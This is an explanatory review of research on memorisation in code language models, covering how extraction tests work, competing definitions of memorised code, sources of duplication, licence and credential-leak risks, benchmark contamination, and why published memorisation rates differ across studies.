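# Memorisation in code language models: the effects of repetition, entropy, model size and fine-tuning

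## Background: how code models are trained and tested for recall

Code language models are trained heavily on source code. They complete lines, write functions and, in newer versions, build whole programs. Sometimes they reproduce part of an existing file word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) write in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* that memorisation is most pronounced for frequent, low-entropy snippets, increases with model size, and consolidates over fine-tuning.

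A snippet is a short span of code or accompanying text from a training file. Low entropy roughly means predictable. Catal and colleagues measured it by how well the compressor gzip shrinks each snippet, and elsewhere in the paper they call low-entropy snippets "simple". Fine-tuning is a later round of training on a smaller dataset, and consolidation means that the set of memorised snippets settles down during that round. The finding rests on six models with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, or weights), all fine-tuned on the same Python files, which is a narrow base for a general claim. The word "memorisation" is also open to doubt, because a model might guess a simple snippet without having memorised it.

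### Tokens and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, such as `def`, an opening bracket, a run of spaces or a fragment of a longer name. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these chunks. It might split the line `def load_config(path):` into `def`, ` load`, `_config`, `(`, `path` and `):`, though the exact split varies slightly between tokenisers. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, equates 64 bytes of code with about 16 tokens, roughly the length of one edited line. Fifty tokens, a common length in tests of recall, are therefore about three lines.

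Training consists of guessing the next token, over and over. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing a penalty, −log P(true token), which is close to zero when the model gave the true token a probability near one, and large when that probability was near zero.

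Training does not distinguish between learning Python and learning one particular Python file, because both reduce the penalty. If the same licence text appears ten thousand times in the training data, the weights are adjusted towards it ten thousand times. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely describes memorisation as unusually high probability on specific sequences from the training data. It is hard to define "unusually high", because a model can also give high probability to boilerplate that the context makes predictable. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about its own results, and definitions of memorisation differ on where to draw the line.

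Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, starts from untrained weights and runs over an enormous collection of text. For *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) published their data and methods in unusual detail. They assembled about 960 billion tokens covering 607 programming languages. Their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens in all, so it must have seen much of the material more than once.

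Fine-tuning continues training the finished model on a much smaller, more specific dataset, such as one company's repositories (a repository is a project's folder of files together with its history). Catal and colleagues fine-tuned for six epochs (full passes over the data) on 80% of a collection of 1,346 files and 2.6 million tokens. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) used 20,000 Java files and three epochs. Far more organisations can afford to fine-tune a large model than to pre-train one, and Salerno and colleagues stress that the small, curated datasets they use may well be proprietary or sensitive.

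Catal and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA places two thin matrices beside a large weight matrix, and their product acts as a correction to it. Catal and colleagues used rank 4, at which a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 32,768 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

### From probabilities to text

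A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Most people who sample adjust the probabilities first. The temperature divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities, and a value below 1 favours the most likely candidate. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 73%, 23% and 4%. Nucleus or top-p sampling then keeps only the smallest group of top candidates whose combined probability reaches a set total. With a total of 95%, the third candidate is dropped because the first two already hold 96%. Catal and colleagues used these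 settings with five outputs per prompt, reasoning that real users sample too. Salerno and colleagues decoded greedily.

The choice of decoding method can greatly affect measured recall. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 95%. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage with certainty. It would do so even at 40% per token if the true token always ranked first, but it fails if the true token ranks lower at any position. Plain sampling, without the adjustments above, has a chance of 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Five attempts raise the chance of at least one success to roughly one in three. At 99% per token, a single sampled attempt succeeds 61% of the time. Two studies could therefore test the same model on the same snippets and report different rates because they used different decoding methods. The study designs also differ in several other ways.

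### An extraction test, step by step

Suppose that the following lines sit somewhere in a model's training data. They are invented, and shorter than the passages in a real test.

```python
# Retry policy for the Larkfield billing service
MAX_RETRIES = 7
BACKOFF_SECONDS = [2, 3, 5, 11, 19]

def should_retry(attempt, error):
    if attempt >= MAX_RETRIES:
        return False
    return error.code in (429, 503)
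```

The tester cuts the snippet in two, say just after `BACKOFF_SECONDS = [`. The model receives the first part, the prefix, as a prompt, and the tester holds back the second part, the suffix. The model generates as many tokens as the suffix contains, and the tester compares this output with the suffix.

The output is an exact match if it begins `2, 3, 5, 11, 19]` and agrees with the file from there to the closing bracket. That list is hard to guess, so the match is good evidence that the model retained something from this file or a copy of it. If the output instead begins `1, 2, 4, 8, 16]`, the textbook doubling series, and then continues with the right function, it is not an exact match. A more lenient test might still count it as a near-verbatim match because most of the tokens agree, even though the model missed the one part specific to this snippet.

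If the cut is moved down to just after `def should_retry(attempt, error):`, the remaining text is a sensible way to finish the function. The two numbers at the end are the standard web codes for "too many requests" and "service unavailable", the natural cases for trying again. A good model could score an exact match without having seen the file in training, so we can infer very little about memory from the result, even though the file and procedure are the same.

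Salerno and colleagues use a formal version of the test from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if some string p of k tokens precedes s in the training data and the model, given p, produces s under greedy decoding. The exact match rate is the share of successes when the test is run on a thousand or more snippets. Salerno and colleagues prompted with up to 250 tokens and asked for the next 50, while Catal and colleagues prompted with the first half of 100-token snippets and asked for the second.

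The test requires knowing what was in the training data, which most developers do not disclose. Salerno and colleagues therefore worked with StarCoder2, a family of models with a public training set, and Catal and colleagues built their own fine-tuning set from repositories newer than the models. A failed test proves less than a successful one, since a different or longer prompt might have produced the suffix. Both groups treat their rates as lower bounds on what the models retain.

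### Why source code repeats so much

Programmers often copy code, and GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, lets them copy, or "fork", a whole repository with one click. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of the files they gathered were exact duplicates, which they attributed to forking and copy-pasting. An older study by Lopes and colleagues examined 428 million Python, Java and JavaScript files and found that 70% of the code consisted of clones of earlier files, according to *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024). A few files recur far more often. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019), a study of the Software Heritage archive of public code, reports that thousands of distinct file contents each occur more than 100,000 times.

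People often copy whole folders of code at once. *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects* (2021) found that 99.7% of exact file copies kept the file's name and 77.2% also kept the names of the four folders above it, as one would expect when someone copies a popular utility library into a new project. However, 86% of the files in that collection had no exact copy. The amount of duplication a study finds depends heavily on which repositories it collects.

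Software also generates repetitive files. *Jupyter Notebooks on GitHub* (2020) describes an earlier study in which researchers inspected a sample of nearly identical Python files. Most of the files contained set-up code that the web framework Django generates for each new application.

Files that are otherwise different also share some text. Over 15% of the code files in the OpenCoder collection open with a copyright notice, and Python programs that use the same library tend to import it with the same line. Chopra cites Gabel and Su, who found that code is largely redundant at a scale of one to seven lines. A 50-token suffix falls within that range.

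Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, found a substantial share of duplicates in many of the ten public datasets he checked, and large training pipelines now routinely remove duplicate files. Huang and colleagues first removed exact copies and then near-identical ones, which eliminated a further 6% of files. They removed copyright notices in a separate step, because removing duplicate files doesn't remove a header shared by many different files.

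Version history is a newer source of repetition. Some recent training sets include every past version of a file so that models learn how code changes. Chopra found that, in a random sample of 306 public repositories, the typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the repository's current code. In 25 mature projects the figure was 89. Each edit changes a few lines and leaves the rest unchanged, so no two versions are identical and a filter for exact copies catches none of them. A filter for near-identical files, run across the versions, reduces the total to about two copies. Chopra leaves open whether these near-copies drive memorisation as strongly as exact repeats do.

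### Why verbatim recall matters

Licences for public code commonly require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name and the licence. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that CodeParrot, an open model for Python, reproduced a function from a repository under the Apache licence. A developer who pasted that function into a product could breach the licence without knowing it. Such cases may be uncommon. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), ChatGPT produced code that might violate a copyleft licence (one that requires users to share derived code on the same terms) in at most 3.35% of cases, though the chance rose when the prompt contained more of the surrounding code.

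The law is still unsettled. A group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot, alleging that it sometimes emits identical copies of its training code and that this becomes more likely as the model gets larger. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026), writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But the court rejected their claim under a statute that forbids removing copyright information from a work, because in its view Copilot creates new works that never contained any. The ruling did not cover two claims for breach of contract.

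Secrets raise a different problem because a single leak can do harm. Programmers regularly leave passwords and access keys in public code. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) cites a 2019 count that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories. The outputs that Yang and colleagues collected included a configuration that appeared usable, with a public network address, a username and a password. A random key should be hard for a model to memorise, but the risk is greater if the key recurs across repositories.

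Recall also distorts the tests developers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and a model passes a task if its repair satisfies hidden tests. The original repairs are public, so a model may have trained on the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, for certain tasks, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that, for each model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and for more than 18% the model could recall concrete parts of the repair or its tests. Anthropic still uses such benchmarks but, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), screens them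 for signs of memorisation and leaves the flagged tasks out of its headline results. Chopra found that a typical benchmark repair survives in 18 later versions of the files it changed, so training on version histories could make this problem worse.

Newer models still reproduce memorised code. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to write 186 complete programs from descriptions, without internet access, and measured the share of 12-token sequences in each program that also occurred in the original public repository. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. All 13 models worked from the same descriptions, so predictable code alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Recall did not clearly improve success. The three models' pass rates on their high-overlap tasks differed from their rates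 on other tasks by −0.6, +9.6 and +5.3 percentage points, and with so few tasks in each group, differences of that size could easily be chance.

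## What counts as memorised code

An extraction test compares a model's output with its training data, and researchers disagree about which results count as memorisation. Some require the exact text that followed the prompt in the training file. Others accept a match with any training file, or a close match. Some also check whether a model that never saw the file would have produced the same text. The choice of definition affects the claim about frequent, predictable snippets, because under the last definition repetition makes a text count as less memorised.

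### Exact continuation of a training prefix

Salerno and colleagues define memorisation as extractability with k tokens of context, a definition taken from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). For example, suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model, decoding greedily, continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

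How much text counts as memorised depends heavily on k. In a test set that deliberately over-represented repeated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450. Studies that use different values of k can therefore classify the same string differently.

Exact matching misses some obvious recall. One passage of the Apache licence occurred 5,526 times in the training data, but it counted as not memorised because the model added an extra comment marker (`//`) to an otherwise correct continuation. The test also fails when two files share a prefix and then diverge, because greedy decoding can produce only one of the two continuations. Among sequences that occurred 100 times, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. Carlini and colleagues kept the narrower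 test for their main results because searching 800 gigabytes of text for every output takes too much computing.

The definition also covers text that a model could produce without memorising it. One list of test names, which occurred only twice in the data, counted as memorised. The prompt ended with `groupby4_noskew` and `groupby5`, and the model continued with `groupby5_map`, `groupby5_map_skew` and so on, following the pattern that the prompt had already set for `groupby4`.

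### Identical clones anywhere in the output

Yang and colleagues count a string as memorised if some prompt makes the model generate it and it also occurs in the training data. The output need not continue a training prefix. Taken literally, the definition would include training text that a user pastes into the prompt and the model copies back. In most of their runs, however, they gave the model either no prompt or only the opening line of a function from a file outside the training set.

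They then searched the outputs for Type-1 clones, fragments identical to training code down to the comments and spacing. Their search tool, Simian, reports clones of at least six lines by default, and they kept that minimum to exclude lines such as `a = 1`, which appear in many files. They rejected looser matching, such as comparing runs of three words, because the rules of a programming language force certain tokens to appear together and a loose search would flag them all.

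Six lines is a tool setting, though, and doesn't reliably separate memorised code from coincidental matches. A model could easily guess six lines of common import statements, but guessing even one line that contains a random key is practically impossible.

### Near-verbatim matches

A close match needs a measure of closeness. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four tokens. For each length n, p_n is the share of runs in the output that also occur in the original, and the score is

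BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as memorised if it scored above 0.75.

In a 50-token suffix, one wrong token in the middle prevents one token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four from matching, which lowers the score to about 0.95. A suffix with four scattered wrong tokens still passes, with a score of 0.79, but one with five scores 0.73 and fails. Ippolito and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at examples. They found up to twice as many memorised sequences with it as with exact matching, but warned that it might both overcount and undercount, and that a human reader might not regard every match as a copy.

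Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, instead used normalised edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. They allowed a distance of up to 0.1, so a 200-character passage can contain 20 wrong characters and still count as memorised.

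Both measures treat code as plain text. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed a score that also reflects how a program is built. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

- BLEU is the ordinary score described above.
- BLEU_weight compares single tokens only, and gives keywords of the language, such as `return`, five times the weight of other tokens.
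- Match_ast compares syntax trees, which show how the constructs of a program nest inside one another. It is the share of the original's subtrees that also occur in the output, ignoring the names of variables and functions.
- Match_df compares data flow, meaning which variable gets its value from which. It is the share of the original's links that recur in the output, again ignoring names.

The last part catches errors that the others miss. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a function returns `y` when it should return `x`, but its BLEU score is still about 95 out of 100 and its tree score is 100.

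Catal and colleagues gave each part a weight of 0.25 and counted a score above 0.85 as "fuzzy" memorisation. In another of Ren and colleagues' examples, the output differs from the original only in the name of a variable. The four parts score 75.71, 76.46, 100 and 100, which average to 88.04, so the output would count as fuzzy memorisation. (A caption in the same paper gives 83.97 for this example, which would fall just below the threshold.) If the tree and data flow match perfectly, the two text scores only have to average more than 0.70. This makes the measure lenient towards conventional code, because a model can often guess the structure of a routine loop without having seen that particular loop.

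### Counterfactual memorisation

All of these definitions compare an output with a text, so they cannot distinguish recall from a good guess, such as the natural ending of `should_retry` in the earlier example. To tell them apart, we need to know what the model would have written if it had never trained on the text. We can estimate this with a reference model trained without the text.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the original definition for models that assign labels, for example to images. Let A be the training algorithm, S the training set, and x_i an example with label y_i. Then

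mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S gives y_i for x_i] − Pr[model trained on S without example i gives y_i for x_i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted this to text. They measured the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly, instead of whether it predicts a label correctly. If models trained on a document predict 90% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 40%, the document scores 0.5. Training involves chance, so comparing a single pair of models gives too noisy a result. They therefore trained 400 small models on each of three collections of English text, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Each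 document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. Carlini and colleagues considered but rejected this kind of definition because training hundreds of large models for one measurement is impractical. There is also no agreed cut-off for how high a document must score to count as memorised by a language model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition and requires only that the difference be "large".

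A document can score low for different reasons. Templated financial news scored about 0.04, because models not trained on a given article had still trained on many like it. Badly garbled text also scored low, because even the models trained on it failed to learn it.

Repeated text scored low too. Among roughly 38,000 English news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. Removing one copy leaves the others, so the models trained "without" an article had often been trained on another copy of it. The same logic applies to code. The claim that models memorise frequent snippets most therefore needs either a definition based on matching text or a reference model trained on none of the copies.

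Pappu and colleagues took the second approach for code completion. They count a snippet as memorised if the tested model reproduces it under greedy decoding and the reference model does not. Strictly, each snippet would need its own reference model, but they used a single one trained on none of the test snippets. This takes far less compute and also keeps any copies of a snippet within the test set out of the reference model's training data.

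Catal and colleagues do something similar when they discard snippets that a model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. But they sample outputs randomly, which adds an error that greedy decoding avoids. Suppose a model reproduces a snippet in one out of three rounds of five samples on average, both before and after fine-tuning. If each version gets one round, there is a 22% chance (2/3 × 1/3) that the earlier one fails and the fine-tuned one succeeds, so that the snippet is wrongly counted as memorised during fine-tuning.

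### Four cases compared

A model might exactly reproduce each of these four pieces of code from its training set: the line `a = 1`; the full text of the MIT licence at the top of a file, about twenty lines that recur in many projects; a getter, a two-line method that returns a stored value; and a random password that occurs in only one file.

| Training text | Exact continuation | Clone of six lines or more | Near-verbatim match | Counterfactual, one copy removed |
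|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 1` | Yes, if tested alone | No | Too short for ordinary BLEU | No |
| MIT licence | Yes | Yes | Yes by BLEU; unclear by CodeBLEU | No |
| Getter | Yes | No, unless the match extends to six lines | Yes | No |
| Unique password | Yes | Only if the lines around it match too | Yes, and often even with the wrong password | Yes |

The line `a = 1` has only three tokens, so it is awkward to score with ordinary BLEU, which relies partly on matching four-token sequences. Studies exclude such short lines by setting a minimum length: 50 tokens for Carlini and colleagues, six lines for Yang and colleagues, and ten tokens for Pappu and colleagues.

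The definitions differ most on the licence. A model that reproduces all twenty lines has surely stored them in some form, but the counterfactual score is close to zero because removing one copy leaves thousands of others. If we removed every copy, the same output would probably count as memorised. CodeBLEU has a separate problem, because a licence contains no variables and the data-flow part therefore divides by zero. If the software then records a zero, the total cannot exceed 0.75, and even one changed word makes a licence fail Catal and colleagues' threshold.

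The generated getter matches the file, which is all the text-based definitions can show. The counterfactual definition excludes its two lines because the reference model would very likely write them too. That seems right for measuring what the model has retained from a particular file. It is less useful for someone worried about licences, since the output is identical to the file whether or not the model memorised it.

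Lenient matching can count a function as memorised even when the model hasn't reproduced the password in it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, by Meeus and colleagues, describes a function that fetches book ratings from the website Goodreads and contains a hard-coded access key. The model reproduced the function almost perfectly but put a variable name where the key should have been. The output scored 0.88 on BLEU and 0.89 on CodeBLEU, so it passes both thresholds without revealing the key. Testing whether a model leaks passwords therefore requires comparing the passwords themselves. Yang and colleagues partly did this by scanning the outputs separately for keys and addresses.

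### What a reference model changes in practice

Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, an older model trained on a different collection of web text, as their reference model instead of training one. Given their test prompts, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. Some of the 6% were easy to guess, such as a list of prices rising in regular steps. Others, including a passage from Eisenhower's farewell address, were probably in both training sets. Because of this overlap, using an existing model as the reference can make guessable text look more common than it is.

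Meeus and colleagues came closer to a proper comparison for code by using two released checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) of the open model OLMo-3-32B. The tested model was a checkpoint from the end of a later training stage, and the reference was one from before that stage. They prompted both with the first line of a function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and counted a BLEU score of at least 0.75 as a near-verbatim match.

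One of the functions builds a web address for Baidu's translation service. Both checkpoints wrote plausible versions. The later checkpoint's version picks a random number between 32,768 and 65,536, as the training file does, while the earlier one's uses a range from 1 to 1,000,000. Without the earlier version, we could not tell whether the training file's range was just the usual way to write such a function.

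Of 5,000 Python functions from CraneCode, a collection of filtered and rewritten code, the later checkpoint reproduced 1.6% near-verbatim and the earlier one 1.2%. Only 0.5% were counterfactually memorised, so most of what a plain extraction test would report here was code the model could already produce before this stage of training.

The 0.5% counterfactual figure covers functions that the later checkpoint reproduced and the earlier one did not. Subtracting the checkpoints' overall rates, 1.6% and 1.2%, gives 0.4 points, but this also deducts any functions that only the earlier checkpoint reproduced. The later checkpoint reproduced about 80 functions and the earlier one about 60. About 25 of the 80 were new, so both checkpoints reproduced about 55, and only the earlier one reproduced about 5. Because the published percentages are rounded, the 5 could be anything from 0 to 12. If some functions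 really were lost, that suggests some noise in the 25 as well, since functions that can drop out between checkpoints for incidental reasons can presumably come in the same way.

Across the models and programming languages studied, between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions were counterfactually memorised. The reference rates varied much more, reaching 4.3% for Rust. The Rust code came from a collection that was also used in the earlier training, so the reference could already have memorised some of it. For that collection, the comparison measures only the effect of further exposure.

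Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier checkpoint is an imperfect reference. Between the two checkpoints, the model trained on much more than the tested functions, and it may have become better at writing code in general. Some apparent memorisation could then be better guessing, which would make the counterfactual rate too high. The rate could also be too low, because a reference that has seen a near-copy of a function may reproduce it from memory, and the comparison then excludes a genuine case. Meeus and colleagues think the 1.2% reflects either such near-copies or boilerplate that is predictable from context, but the rates alone are not enough to tell which. The 0.5% is best read as a rough estimate of what one stage of training added, and it is a poor guide to how much the model retains in total.

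### The same logic in different text

Verbatim tests miss cases where a model reproduces what a function does but writes it differently. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorisation. They count a function as memorised in this way if the later checkpoint's version behaves like the original but has a BLEU score below 0.75, and the earlier checkpoint's version behaves differently. To compare behaviour, an AI coding agent ran the functions on about ten inputs each and checked whether at least 80% of the results matched. One training function held sales commission rates for three Bulgarian cities. Given only the function's first line, the later checkpoint organised the code differently but listed the same cities with almost the same rates, for a BLEU score of 0.26, while the earlier checkpoint made up rates for four American cities. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions,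 depending on the model and language. These rates do not describe code in general, because the study used only functions whose logic an owner might want to protect, which were 7% to 10% of those it screened. For OLMo-3-32B, text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved like the original, and 66.9% of the functions it flagged did not behave like the original, for example because the shared text was boilerplate or documentation.

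## How the main studies measure memorisation and why their rates differ

Published memorisation rates run from below 1% to almost 90%, and even the rate for a single model can vary widely depending on how its training data is sampled. The 6-billion-parameter model that Carlini and colleagues tested reproduced 65% of the sequences in a sample of its training data that deliberately over-represented repeated text, and 7% of those in a random sample.

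Most of the evidence about code comes from six studies. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, by Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), compares code models with models of ordinary English. The other five are by Carlini, Yang, Salerno, Catal, Meeus and their colleagues. Extraction studies commonly split 100-token sequences into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token target, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Of the six, only the studies by Al-Kaswan and Catal follow this convention throughout.

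| Study | Models and language | Sample | Prompt | Decoding | What counts as a match | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 125 million to 6 billion parameters; mixed text and code | About 50,000 sequences per length, spread evenly over duplication counts up to about 900 | Up to 450 tokens | Greedy | Exact, next 50 tokens | Sequences tested |
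| Yang and colleagues | CodeParrot, 110 million and 1.5 billion; Python | 20,000 model outputs in the main runs | Usually none, or a function's opening line | Random, from the k likeliest tokens | Identical clone of six lines or more, anywhere in the training data | Outputs, or no share at all (a count of distinct clones) |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | CodeGen, CodeParrot and others, 110 million to 16 billion; Python | 1,000 spans that CodeGen-2B-Mono had completed from 100 tokens | 50 tokens | Greedy | Exact, next 50 tokens | Those pre-selected spans |
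| Salerno and colleagues, pre-training test | StarCoder2, 3, 7 and 15 billion; Java | 1,000 spans with more than three duplicates | 100 to 250 tokens | Greedy | Exact, next 50 tokens | Spans tested |
| Salerno and colleagues, fine-tuning test | The same models after fine-tuning; Java | 1,000 spans at each of four duplication levels | 100 to 250 tokens | Greedy | Exact, next 50 tokens | Spans tested at that level |
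| Catal and colleagues | CodeGen-Mono, CodeLlama-Python and DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 to 13 billion; Python | 3,000 random snippets from the fine-tuning set | 50 tokens | Five random samples | Exact, or CodeBLEU above 0.85 | Snippets tested, leaving out those the model reproduced before fine-tuning |
| Meeus and colleagues | OLMo-3, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, 7 to 32 billion; five languages | Up to 5,000 functions per collection, chosen for their logic | Opening line and up to 250 tokens of earlier code | Greedy | BLEU of at least 0.75 for the whole function, and below that for the reference model | Functions tested |

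### How the choice of snippets sets the rate

A memorisation rate is an average over the snippets in a test. Let r_d be the rate for snippets that occur d times in the training data, and w_d the share of such snippets in the test. Then

overall rate = Σ_d w_d × r_d

Two studies can find the same memorisation rate at each level of repetition (r_d) and still report different overall rates, because their samples contain different proportions of repeated snippets. Suppose a model reproduces 2% of unique snippets and 60% of heavily repeated ones. If 1% of the test snippets are heavily repeated and the rest are unique, the overall rate is 2.6%. If half are heavily repeated, the overall rate is 31%.

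Carlini and colleagues deliberately oversampled heavily repeated sequences. These are so rare that a random sample of 50,000 would contain almost none, so they drew 1,000 sequences from each of a series of narrow bands, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861 copies. This is a good way to study trends, but they caution that the absolute rate in this sample is not particularly important. To estimate the overall rate, they drew 100,000 sequences at random. The largest model then reproduced the last 50 tokens of 1,000-token sequences 7% of the time, even though it had twice as much context as in the test that gave 65%. GPT-2 XL, which was trained on a different collection, did so 2% of the time.

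The pre-training test by Salerno and colleagues has a similar bias. They considered only spans with more than three duplicates in the training data, partly because controlling the count more finely would have taken too much computing. The resulting rate of 54.9% for StarCoder2-15B is therefore weak evidence about code that occurs once. They selected spans by duplication alone, although their abstract describes the figure as 54.9% of "extractable" data, which could suggest that they first checked whether a model could produce each span.

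Al-Kaswan and colleagues checked that a model could reproduce each sample before using it in their test. They took Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub and cut a 150-token span from a random place in each. They gave the first 100 tokens to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and kept the span only if the model produced the remaining 50 exactly. They then picked 1,000 of these spans at random. In the test, every model received only the middle 50 tokens and had to produce the last 50. The score therefore measures how often a model can complete a span from 50 tokens when CodeGen-2B-Mono can complete it from 100.

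CodeGen-2B-Mono itself scored 30.3%. It would have scored 100% with the full 100 tokens, because the test included only spans it had reproduced under that condition. The paper does not give the share of candidate spans that passed, so we cannot convert the scores into rates for duplicated Python in general. If 5% had passed, for example, 30.3% of the test would be about 1.5% of the candidates.

The filter biases the test towards models related to CodeGen-2B-Mono, because it excluded any span that CodeGen-2B-Mono had not memorised, even if another model had. The larger models in the same family, CodeGen-6B-Mono and CodeGen-16B-Mono, scored 38.2% and 47.1%, while CodeGen2-7B scored 11.6% and InCoder 11.5%. Because of this bias and the difference in model size, the scores do not show that InCoder memorises a quarter as much of its training data as CodeGen-16B-Mono.

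CodeParrot, an unrelated model about half the size of CodeGen-2B-Mono, scored 31.4%, so model family does not fully explain the differences. CodeParrot probably scored this high because its training data came from the same source as the test. Yang and colleagues report that its developers took their Python files from Google's BigQuery copy of GitHub, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues drew their test from there too. Many of the other developers did not publish their training data, so a low score from one of their models could mean that it memorises little or that it never trained on these files.

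The filter also lets in code that CodeGen-2B-Mono could guess, so the 1,000 spans include both recalled and guessable code, in unknown proportions.

Catal and colleagues come closest to a representative sample. They drew 3,000 snippets at random from their fine-tuning data, about 14% of its tokens, so their rates, which they describe as low, can be read as rough estimates for the whole fine-tuning set. They then discarded the snippets each model could already reproduce before fine-tuning, so the six models were tested on somewhat different sets. A model that already writes good Python will probably lose more of the predictable snippets.

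The functions that Meeus and colleagues tested are hard for a model to reproduce for two reasons. Their bodies have 10 to 50 lines, so at about 16 tokens a line even the shortest is about three times as long as the usual 50-token target, which gives the model more chances to diverge. Selecting functions with meaningful logic also removed much of the boilerplate. A model that reproduces about 1% of such functions could still reproduce short, repeated spans at a far higher rate.

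Yang and colleagues generated code with the models and then looked for matches in the training data, rather than sampling training snippets. Their rates are therefore shares of the output and don't measure how much of the training data a model has memorised. About 57% of CodeParrot's outputs and 43% of those from its smaller version contained at least one clone. An output of 512 tokens is roughly 30 lines of code and a clone needs only six, so an output can count towards the 57% even if most of it is new.

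In the same paper, Yang and colleagues generated 20,000 outputs each from InCoder and StarCoder, ranked them by a score designed to detect memorised code, and searched GitHub for clones of the top 100. They found clones of 81% of these outputs for InCoder and 75% for StarCoder. When they ranked CodeParrot's 512-token outputs in the same way, the share with clones rose from around 57% to 79%. The figures for InCoder and StarCoder are therefore no evidence that these models memorise more than CodeParrot.

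### Longer prompts

With the model and the snippets held fixed, the length of the prompt still changes the rate. StarCoder2-15B reproduced the following shares of Salerno and colleagues' 1,000 pre-training spans:

| Prompt length | Exact match rate |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 45.5% |
| 150 tokens | 50.6% |
| 200 tokens | 53.6% |
| 250 tokens | 54.9% |

Each additional 50 tokens of prompt raised the rate by less than the previous 50. Carlini and colleagues found that the rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the prompt length. Between 50 and 450 tokens, their largest model gained about 10 percentage points per doubling, while StarCoder2-15B gained about 7. The models and texts differ too much for a precise conversion between prompt lengths, but prompting with 50 tokens should give a noticeably lower rate than prompting with 250.

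A longer prompt helps extract memorised code partly because it identifies the source file. Thousands of files may share the same three lines, so a model that has memorised several of those files may continue the wrong one. A 20-line prompt may occur in only one file. But a longer prompt also makes code easier to predict without memorisation, because it shows more of the names, coding habits and patterns that the next lines are likely to repeat.

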